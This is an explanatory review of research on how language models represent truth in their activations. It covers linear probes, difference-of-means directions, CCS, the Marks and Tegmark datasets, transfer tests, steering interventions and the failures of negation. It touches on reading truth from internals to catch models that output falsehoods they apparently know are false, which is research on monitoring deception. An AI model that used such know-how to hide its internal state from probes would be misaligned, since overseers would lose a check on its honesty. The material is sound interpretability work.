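# The Geometry of Truth Representations in Language Model Activations

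## Activations, directions and the measures used to study them

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. When the text is a factual statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "The city of Paris is in Peru", the activations tend to differ according to whether the statement is true. A simple classifier that receives only the activations can often distinguish true statements from false ones, even for statements it was not trained on. Researchers who study the geometry of truth representations examine how these activations are positioned relative to one another. They test whether a straight line runs from false statements to true ones, whether the same line works for statements about cities and about arithmetic, and whether the arrangement is curved or needs extra dimensions.

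One practical reason to study truth representations is that models sometimes produce false text even when they apparently have the correct information, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth*. A reliable way to read truth from a model's activations would let people catch this without relying on the output. The experiments require access to a model's internals, so researchers run them on models with public weights, such as the LLaMA and Gemma families.

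### From a sentence to a vector

A model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each token a vector of d numbers. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes how the model processes these vectors. Together they form the starting state of the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the current state, using an attention mechanism (which moves information between tokens) and a small neural network, and adds the update to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation vector is the state of the residual stream for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and d = 4,096, so a ten-token sentence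 yields 320 activation vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Most studies keep one vector per statement.

Researchers usually take the activation vector from the end of the sentence. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the vector above "Paris" cannot depend on a country named later, and only the last position can draw on the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark also had experimental grounds for this choice. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a true statement placing Toronto in Canada, stored the activations, and swapped them one at a time into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Swaps above the last word and the closing full stop were among those that pushed the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The full stop has an advantage over the last word, where the largest differences sometimes concern the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" cluster together whether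 they are true or false. The convention of reading at the full stop has exceptions, however. In LLaMA-2-70B, the same swaps picked out the full stop for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

### Directions and probes

Interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of the d numbers, so it does not need its own neuron. They also assume that moving an activation along this direction strengthens the concept in it. If truth works this way, some vector points from the activations of false statements toward those of true ones. Six invented statements in an imaginary model with d = 2 can show how researchers look for this vector.

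| Statement | Label | Activation | Centred | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru | true | (9, 3) | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (11, 5) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in France | true | (13, 7) | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Lima is in Egypt | false | (7, 3) | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |
| Cairo is in France | false | (9, 5) | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
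| Paris is in Peru | false | (11, 7) | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

Centring subtracts the average activation, here (10, 5), from every vector. This removes what all the statements share, so that statements can be classified as true or false by the sign of their scores.

A score is the dot product of an activation and a direction, calculated by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. For "Paris is in France", with activation (3, 2), and the direction (1, 0), the score is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3. When the direction has length one, the score is the activation's projection, which is how far it extends along that direction.

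The difference of means is the simplest way to find a candidate direction. The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0), which points along (1, 0). Marks and Tegmark write it as θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and call the resulting classifier a mass-mean probe. A probe is any small classifier trained to read a property from activations.

Logistic regression is the other standard probe. It gives each statement a probability of being true, σ(w·x) with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and adjusts the vector w to make the known labels as probable as possible. A score w·x of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and a score of −1 gives 0.27. On the six statements, the method finds the direction (1, −1), which separates true from false perfectly, whereas the scores of true and false statements overlap along (1, 0).

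The activations for "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in Egypt", which share a city but differ in truth value, differ by (2, 0). This is exactly the difference of means, so (1, 0) is a better truth direction than (1, −1). The choice of city moves activations along (1, 1), which interferes with scores along (1, 0), and logistic regression tilts its direction to (1, −1) to cancel the interference. A probe can therefore have excellent accuracy and still point somewhat away from the feature it detects. Marks and Tegmark use this argument to prefer the difference of means for estimating the direction in which a model represents truth. When they only want to classify more data of the same kind, they tilt the boundary too, multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix.

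Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. In the example, the top component is roughly (0.77, 0.64), which accounts for 93% of the variance and mostly tracks the city. PCA uses no labels, so a plot in which true and false statements separate is fairly strong evidence that truth is a prominent feature of those activations. The separation also reflects the dataset, because truth appears in the top components only if not much else varies. Marks and Tegmark wrote their main datasets with that in mind.

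### Scoring a probe and comparing directions

Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Three true and three false statements make nine pairs. Along (1, 0), the true statement scores higher in six pairs and ties in two, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Along (1, −1), the true statement scores higher in all nine pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

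An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores rank true and false cases no better than chance, while an AUROC of 0 means that they rank them perfectly but in reverse order. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Some of its probes were fitted only on trials in which the prescribed answer was also the true one. When such a probe is tested on trials that prescribe the false answer, an AUROC below 0.5 for truth is equivalent to one above 0.5 for the prescribed answer, because the two labels are opposites. The activations still contained information about truth, since probes fitted on both kinds of trial ranked the true and false cases perfectly.

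Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, regardless of their lengths. For (1, 0) and (1, −1) it is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which means the angle between them is 45 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 between two probes is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though most of each direction is unshared. Because real activations vary far more along some directions than others, some researchers use a weighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity.

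### Why a clean separation can mean nothing

In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate all the true statements in a dataset of hundreds from all the false ones, though such a separation would be remarkable in two dimensions.

A flat boundary in d dimensions has d + 1 adjustable numbers: the d entries of w and an offset b. The boundary separates n labelled points if w and b solve the n equations w·x + b = ±1, with the sign given by each point's label. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no avoidable alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane), these equations have a solution for every labelling. For example, a line can separate the black corners from the white ones however three corners of a square are coloured, but not when all four are coloured with one diagonal pair black and the other white.

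A linear classifier can usually separate randomly labeled points perfectly until their number approaches 2d, where d is the number of dimensions. LLaMA3-8B represents each statement with 4,096 numbers, so this limit is about 8,200 statements. The datasets that Bürger and colleagues use are much smaller, with 354 statements in the Spanish–English translation set and 1,496 in the cities set. A classifier could therefore find a perfect linear separator for either set even if "true" and "false" were assigned at random.

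Real training sets behave much as the argument predicts. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each and found a linear separator with zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. Statements about cities were linearly separable at 26 layers, and a sarcasm dataset was separable at all 28. The fitting procedure did not always converge, so the other 16 cases may also be separable.

A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss cannot predict the labels of new points. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, trained probes on 1,000 activations with random labels and tested them on portions left out of training. Average accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486 in three models, and no layer exceeded 0.53. The same kind of probe reached at least 0.99 with real labels, which recorded whether the model had received an image. Only results on held-out data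 count as evidence about the representation, so Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the rest.

A probe's accuracy on held-out data can still partly reflect memorisation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word type an arbitrary label, which a probe could memorise and apply to new sentences. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer them. Truth probes could memorise in a similar way when the same cities or companies appear in both training and test statements, so holding out a whole topic is a much harder test.

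### Three claims about truth directions

"Models represent truth linearly" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that a linear probe can read truth from activations, and it has ample support. *DePass* (2025), for instance, reports held-out accuracies often above 90% in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models.

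A stronger claim is that truth occupies a single dimension. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a preprint on small models, explicitly claims that one axis separated true from false and that adding any other tested component raised the AUROC by at most 0.02. The evidence is weak, because that axis reached only 0.795 on one dataset and 0.656 on another, and because a result like this is nearly guaranteed within a single dataset. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem showing that if two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. Projecting out the difference of means makes the averages equal, so removing that one direction always removes everything a linear probe could use. The number of dimensions is an interesting question only across several kinds of statement, because each kind has its own difference of means and these differences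 can span more than one independent direction.

The strongest claim is that the same direction separates true from false statements on every topic. Bürger and colleagues describe the alternative as a set of "narrow truth directions", each for one type of statement. A probe's success on a mixture of topics does not show that they share a truth direction. For example, if true and false city statements sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and true and false sums at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the two topics have perpendicular truth directions, and a probe trained on cities scores every sum at zero. Yet the direction (1, 1) gives every true item 1 and every false item −1, so a probe trained on both topics would look universal even though the model in the example has no common truth feature. Detecting this requires training a probe on one topic and testing it on another, and comparing the directions themselves.

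### True statements and correct answers

Researchers also differ in what they call truth. Marks and Tegmark study whether a declarative sentence in the input is true. They exclude "What country is Paris in? France", which they treat as a correct answer rather than a true statement, and falsehoods that a model produces because someone asked for a wrong answer. Poulis and colleagues note that other groups look for directions that track whether the model's own output is correct.

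A probe that detects one of the two properties in the activations may not detect the other. When a model has just written a wrong answer, a probe for answer correctness might pick up the model's uncertainty or the difficulty of the question, and neither is necessarily present when the model processes somebody else's false sentence. Some work involves both properties. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, joins a multiple-choice question to each of its four options, gives each combination a truth score, and predicts the option with the highest score.

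For simple, uncontroversial statements, "true" coincides with "widely believed", and Marks and Tegmark say that they cannot distinguish the two with their data.

### The first experiments

The search for truth directions took off with Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted a probe that needed no labels, on the grounds that people may one day be unable to label the questions they most want answered. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes each yes–no question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It centres the two groups of activations separately, to remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. It then looks for a linear probe whose probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for the two versions make this quantity small, on average over all the questions:

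[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term penalises the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one. The other term discourages it from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which end of the resulting direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation scored better in their evaluation.

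Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the average because it had trained on most of the test datasets. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7% on the same activations, so CCS missed much of what a linear probe could find. Prompts that opened with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. However, Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions in the same place had a similar effect, so the model may simply have done worse because the prompt was unusual.

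A more serious problem is that other features can be as consistent as truth. If the questions are divided into two groups by any criterion, a probe that calls "Yes" true in one group and "No" true in the other has zero loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features satisfy the CCS conditions, and built cases in which unsupervised methods found some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that centring removes the most conspicuous difference within the pairs, and that the method then relies on truth being the next most conspicuous.

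Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labelled data. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, recorded activations from OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B, and trained a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to classify the statements. Each test used a topic absent from training. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for LLaMA-2, with LLaMA-2 ranging from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. These averages are slightly inflated because they are for whichever of five layers scored best on the test topics. Asking OPT itself whether the statements were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. On 245 statements that OPT had generated, the classifier's accuracy at the best layer was 64%, or 71% after they tuned the threshold on some of those statements.

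Azaria and Mitchell also shuffled the labels, and training accuracy fell from 86.4% to 62.5%. The network made only five passes through the data, which is a likelier explanation for the drop than their conclusion that it lacked the capacity to memorise the data. Lack of capacity is doubtful because even a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions could fit most random labellings of the roughly 4,600 to 5,500 statements left after holding out one topic, if the points were in general position. The network's accuracy on held-out topics is better evidence that the activations carried something related to truth. But it could not show that the truth-related information lay along a line, because the network could learn a curved boundary. The classifier later failed when other researchers tested it on statements containing "not".

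## True and false statements separate along a line: the Marks and Tegmark study

In a 2023 study, revised in 2024, Marks and Tegmark asked whether earlier probes had detected truth itself or something that merely correlated with it in their training data. They plotted activations from LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, tested probes on datasets unlike those used for training, and altered activations while a model was running.

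### The datasets

They wrote most of their statements from templates with blanks for names or numbers.

| Dataset | Example | Label | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine | true | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in France | false | 1,496 |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor" | false | 354 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" | true | 354 |
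| Larger than | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four | true | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four | false | 1,980 |
| Conjunctions | It is the case both that [city statement] and that [city statement] | true if both parts are | 1,500 |
| Disjunctions | It is the case either that [city statement] or that [city statement] | true if either part is | 1,500 |
| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg | true | 1,200 |
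| Common claims | Rabbits can partially digest memories | false | 4,450 |
| Factual recall | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish | true | 31,960 |

The last three sets, which come from other researchers, are more varied and include some ambiguous or badly formed statements, so Marks and Tegmark used these sets only for testing.

In the template datasets, each false city statement names a country sampled according to how often countries appear in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. In the conjunctions, each part is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so both parts are true about half the time and a probe cannot infer the truth of one part from the truth of the other.

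The number statements use only numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. That leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. Marks and Tegmark avoided small numbers because the earlier LLaMA-13B represents one and ten as much farther apart than fifty and sixty. Including them would have made the size of the numbers dominate the plots.

### Choosing which activations to study

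In the experiment that swapped activations between statements about Toronto and Chicago, the answer changed not only with swaps at the end of the statement but also with swaps at the city name and at the end of the whole prompt, where the model was about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE". Activations at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, since converting them directly into words gives "true" and its variants.

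Marks and Tegmark took activations at the end of the statement, before the model begins to answer, from the deepest layer where swapping them still had an effect. In the 13B model, this was layer 15, at the full stop. For the plots, they gave the model each statement by itself, without the worked true-or-false examples used in the swapping experiment, so nothing in the prompt drew attention to truth.

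### What the plots show

In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements from the template datasets form visibly separate clusters along the top two principal components. The separation appears quickly in the early-middle layers, though somewhat later for conjunctions than for simple statements.

The top component of the cities data also separates true from false statements in several other datasets, including some of the varied ones. This is more impressive than separation within a single dataset because the component was fitted only to the cities data.

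The models differ most clearly when a plot combines "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 7B model, the statements cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty". In the 13B model, both datasets separate into true and false, but in opposite directions, so true "larger than" statements lie on the same side as false "smaller than" ones. In the 70B model, both datasets separate in the same direction.

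Marks and Tegmark also published interactive plots for LLaMA-13B and explained how they prepared the data. When they plot two datasets together, they centre each one separately, which removes any constant offset between them. The plots therefore show whether the directions from false to true are parallel, but not whether one fixed threshold would work for both datasets, because before centring, the true statements of one could have been at the same position along that direction as the false statements of the other.

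In the interactive plots of the "larger than" statements, a second axis also seems to track the absolute difference between the two numbers. True and false statements separate as well when the numbers are close as when they are far apart, so the separation doesn't simply reflect the size of the difference. The company statements don't separate along their own top components, which mostly encode which of three templates a sentence follows, but they do separate along the components found on the city statements.

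### Why datasets can separate in opposite directions

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain two kinds of feature. A feature f⁺ correlates with truth in both datasets, while f⁻ correlates with truth in one and with falsehood in the other. For cities and their negations, f⁻ might represent close association. Beijing and China are closely associated in both the true statement "The city of Beijing is in China" and the false statement "The city of Beijing is not in China". For number comparisons, a feature representing whether the first number is larger would behave the same way.

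A simple calculation shows how this produces the different plots. Suppose f⁺ and f⁻ lie along perpendicular axes, and that the average true and false statements differ by a along f⁺ and by b along f⁻. The difference of means is then (a, b) in one dataset and (a, −b) in the other, and the cosine similarity between the two is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

If f⁻ is three times as strong as f⁺, the cosine is −0.8 and the datasets separate in nearly opposite directions, as the number comparisons do at 13B. If f⁺ is three times as strong as f⁻, the cosine is 0.8 and the datasets separate in similar directions, much as in the 70B plot. If the features are equally strong, the cosine is 0 and the datasets separate at right angles. Cities and negated cities appear to do this at layer 12 of the 13B model, though the angle between them changes from layer to layer.

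Marks and Tegmark propose that small models represent surface properties of a text and that larger ones increasingly represent general concepts, possibly including truth. Three models from one family are thin evidence for a claim about scale, but the explanation can be tested in another way. Adding (a, b) and (a, −b) gives (2a, 0), so training a probe on a dataset together with its opposite should cancel f⁻ and help the probe work elsewhere. (Bürger and colleagues later fitted two axes of this kind to affirmative and negated statements.)

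### Transfer to other datasets

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities or on "larger than" statements, with and without their opposites, and tested them on all the other datasets. They used logistic regression, the difference of means and, when the training data included opposites to pair, CCS. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translations correctly with all three methods. The two kinds of statement share almost no vocabulary and require different knowledge.

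Training on opposites did improve average accuracy. Adding negated city statements helped mostly on negated translations, and this may be only because the probe had now encountered the word "not". Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also helped, and this is better evidence for the explanation, because most of the test sets that improved have nothing to do with numbers.

A probe might pass many of these tests by detecting probable text. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it is 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. For negated statements, the correlation falls to −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations, because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

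As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on some datasets, such as the Spanish translations, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. So the models' activations contain information relevant to truth beyond how plausible the text is.

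A classifier could also use wording to separate true statements from false ones. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a classifier on the same datasets without a language model, using only the words, word pairs and short strings of characters in each statement. Trained and tested on cities, it was right 46% of the time, about chance. On "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, it reached 99% and 97%. In the "larger than" set, statements that begin with "ninety-eight" are nearly always true and those that end with it are nearly always false, so a classifier can learn a weight for each number in each position. High accuracy within these two datasets is therefore no evidence that a model represents truth.

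Garg ran the same comparison for transfer, setting the wording-only classifier beside the published accuracies of the difference-of-means probes:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
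| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Wording can't explain the transfer to Spanish. A better text classifier might score a little above 0.49, but knowledge of Spanish has to come from the model. The negated translations are more convincing evidence than the plain ones, in which truth and probability nearly coincide. A probe that tracked probability would mostly fail on the negations, but these probes scored 0.96 and 0.99.

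Probes trained on a single dataset do much worse on its opposite. The 13B probe trained on "larger than" classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly, almost as bad as the wording-only classifier, whose learned weights all point the wrong way. In the 70B model, where the plot shows a common direction, the same probe reached only 55%. The difference of means from one dataset evidently still contains a lot of f⁻. Using a larger model doesn't reliably fix the problem, since the cities probe did worse on negated cities in the 70B model than in the 13B one.

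### Interventions, and why the best classifier can be the wrong direction

To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark added them to the activations at the end of false Spanish translations and subtracted them for true ones. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse). In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction from cities and negated cities scored 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones, while the logistic regression direction scored 0.33 and 0.52. The gap was smaller at 70B. The difference-of-means direction from the probable-text data still scored 0.70 and 0.54 at 13B, even though it classifies truth poorly.

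The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy can't explain why one direction changed the output so much more. A likelier reason is the tilt that logistic regression adopts to cancel interference from other features. A second example in two dimensions shows how much the tilt helps a classifier and what it costs an intervention. Suppose the average true activation is at (1, 0) and the average false one at (−1, 0), so that the difference of means is δ = (2, 0). Within each class, let the activations follow a normal distribution with this covariance matrix:

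Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The second coordinate has the same average for both classes, but it predicts most of the noise in the first.

The direction that separates the classes best is Σ⁻¹δ, known as the linear discriminant. Here it is proportional to (1, −0.9), which is about 42 degrees from the difference of means. The averages are 2 apart along either (1, 0) or (1, −0.9), but the variance within each class falls from 1 to

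1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² = 0.19

The standard deviation is now 0.44. For normal distributions with equal variance, AUROC equals Φ(s/√2), where s is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The averages are 2 apart, so AUROC is 0.92 when the standard deviation is 1 and above 0.999 when it is 0.44.

Marks and Tegmark prove that, for classes of this kind, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction as the discriminant. That direction is the right choice for classifying such statements. But if the model represents truth along (1, 0), adding a multiple of (1, −0.9) to an activation also changes the unrelated second coordinate.

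Adding the discriminant also changes the truth coordinate too little. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one, according to that direction's own probe. For the discriminant, this means adding about (1.1, −1.0), which changes the probe's score by the full amount but moves the activation only 1.1 of the 2 units between false and true along the truth coordinate. This may partly explain why the logistic regression directions had weaker effects.

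The difference of means recovers the truth direction only if the model's other features are unrelated to truth in the dataset. In the cities dataset, close association is correlated with truth, so it becomes part of the difference of means. Adjusting for covariance would not reveal this, but adding the negated city statements does help.

### Probing and steering along a range of directions

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Sadeghi and Becker examined the directions between these two extremes. They used the family

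w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the discriminant, and as λ grows it approaches the difference of means. In the example above, the angle from the difference of means is 42 degrees at λ = 0, 24 degrees at λ = 1 and 5 degrees at λ = 9. The AUROC at λ = 1 is still 0.99. Real activations have more dimensions than the dataset has examples, so Σ has no inverse and λ must be above zero.

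They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, and on positive and negative reviews. They used each direction both as a probe and to steer the model, which means adding the direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. For truthfulness, they measured the effect of steering by how much the likelihood of the true answer rose relative to the best false one. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

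The best probes were near the point where λ equals the average variance within a class, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across the three models and both concepts. The difference of means had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. In every case, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average within-class variance steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means, and no other direction in the family steered clearly better than the difference of means.

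The angles explain most of this. The probing directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and the researchers could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them before reaching the limit on side effects. If only the component along the difference of means mattered, the probing direction in Llama would steer 38% as well as the difference of means, but the measured figure was 21%. In Gemma the estimate was 33% and the result was 64%, so some other component of the direction also affects the answers in that model.

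The size of the steering gap depends on the prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the steering prompt so that it matched the text used for probing, the probing direction in Gemma steered 1.3 times as strongly as the difference of means. This was mainly because the difference of means had become much less effective. The best steering direction was still on the difference-of-means side of the best probe. They also fitted and tested the truthfulness directions on the same dataset. In addition, a change in relative likelihood does not necessarily change which answer a model gives.

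The difference of means had poor AUROCs on TruthfulQA, whereas in the original study it classified about as well as logistic regression in the larger models. TruthfulQA is much more varied than a set of sentences from one template, so it probably has more noise for a covariance adjustment to cancel. The difference of means may therefore be a poor choice for detecting false answers in realistic text, even where it is the better direction for changing them.

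### Which models have a consistent truth direction

Marks and Tegmark studied only LLaMA-2 models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested eight Llama models and Mistral-7B on six topics. Besides logistic regression and the difference of means, they used a small neural network and a linear support vector machine, which places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest points of each class. To check whether the probes could find a truth direction even in a model that had learned nothing, they also tested a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Held-out AUROCs on statements about animals were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for every probe when the model had its trained weights.

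Probes trained on simple statements also worked on quite different text. In Llama-3.1-8B, they did better than chance at ranking true conjunctions and disjunctions above false ones on every topic, and at ranking correct answers to exam questions above incorrect ones. On the exam questions, they generally beat probes trained on the exam data. Including wrong answers among the worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference.

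Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. Overall, 55.3% of the answers were correct, compared with 64.1% of those the probe classified as true. These figures imply that the filter kept about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones, so it is far from reliable at detecting wrong answers.

The models differed most on negation. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the negations of the same statements. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success:

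| Models | Topics on which probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Mistral-7B succeeded on four topics. The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently, and they attribute earlier probes' failures on statements containing "not" to the models rather than the probes.

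The test is sensible because a probe that detects close association should rank negated statements in reverse and score below 0.5. But the threshold is very low. An AUROC of 0.55 counts as a success just as 1.0 does, so six successes don't show that affirmative and negated statements share a single direction.

The results may also depend on the layer. Bao and colleagues read each model at one layer. For Llama-2-13B they used layer 13, next to the layer where Marks and Tegmark saw cities and negated cities separate along perpendicular directions. In Marks and Tegmark's plots, the two aligned only in later layers. Capability doesn't fully explain the results either. LLaMA-2-70B was not among the eight models, and its difference-of-means probe for cities classified only 37% of the negated statements correctly, half the 13B model's figure.

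## Negation and the second axis: the two-dimensional truth subspace

Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its truth value and changes little else, so negation is a simple test of whether a probe detects truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran this test on classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's, which mostly did worse than guessing. Bürger and colleagues later explained the failure by showing that truth-related differences in the activations lie mainly along two axes, which a probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate.

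### A classifier that fails on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA-30b, which has 60 layers. They used Azaria and Mitchell's six topics and another 10,000 statements about capital cities, took activations from three late layers, and kept the best of ten classifiers for each dataset and layer. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

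| Tested on | Training data | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Other affirmative topics | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.810 |
| Negated facts | Other affirmative topics | 0.408 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Negated facts | All affirmative topics and negated companies | 0.526 | 0.568 | 0.601 |
| Companies | Other affirmative topics | 0.722 | 0.766 | 0.742 |
| Negated companies | Other affirmative topics | 0.555 | 0.460 | 0.431 |
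| Negated companies | All affirmative topics and negated facts | 0.567 | 0.629 | 0.596 |

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers had probably learned some feature that coincides with truth in the training data. One candidate they list is "true and contains no negation", but it doesn't fit the worst results. A classifier that had learned this feature would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time. An accuracy of 37% means the classifier reversed the labels of many negated statements, as it would if it responded to whether each statement would be true without the "not".

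Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers, they gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 or more and negated ones 0.04 or less, so they had learned to detect negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the two groups separately to prevent this. That should have worked for a linear probe, but the reported probes had a hidden layer of 100 units and could use other differences between the groups.

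### Two axes for four kinds of statement

Bürger and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and six topics: cities, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries, and assorted scientific facts. Each topic had an affirmative and a negated dataset. They took activations at the last token of each statement, from layer 12, where true and false statements were farthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

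Their model approximates the activation of each statement as

a ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μᵢ is the average activation of the dataset that the statement belongs to. τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for every topic. Moving from false to true always adds 2t_G. It also adds 2t_P if the statement is affirmative, or subtracts 2t_P if it is negated. Bürger and colleagues therefore call t_G the general truth direction and t_P the polarity-sensitive truth direction.

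They find both vectors by least squares, which means choosing the pair that makes the total squared distance between the real activations and the approximations as small as possible. If the four kinds of statement are equally common, the solution is just a pair of averages:

t_G = average of τ(a − μᵢ)

t_P = average of τp(a − μᵢ)

These averages, t_G and t_P, can be written in terms of differences of means. Let t_A be half the difference between the mean activations for true and false affirmative statements, and let t_N be the same for negated statements. Then t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2, so t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P.

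With t_G and t_P as axes, the model places each kind of statement at a corner of a square:

| Statement | Kind | Position (τ, τp) |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Bhopal is in India | affirmative, true | (1, 1) |
| Indium has the symbol As | affirmative, false | (−1, −1) |
| The Spanish word "dos" does not mean "enemy" | negated, true | (1, −1) |
| The city of Kalininskiy is not in Russia | negated, false | (−1, 1) |

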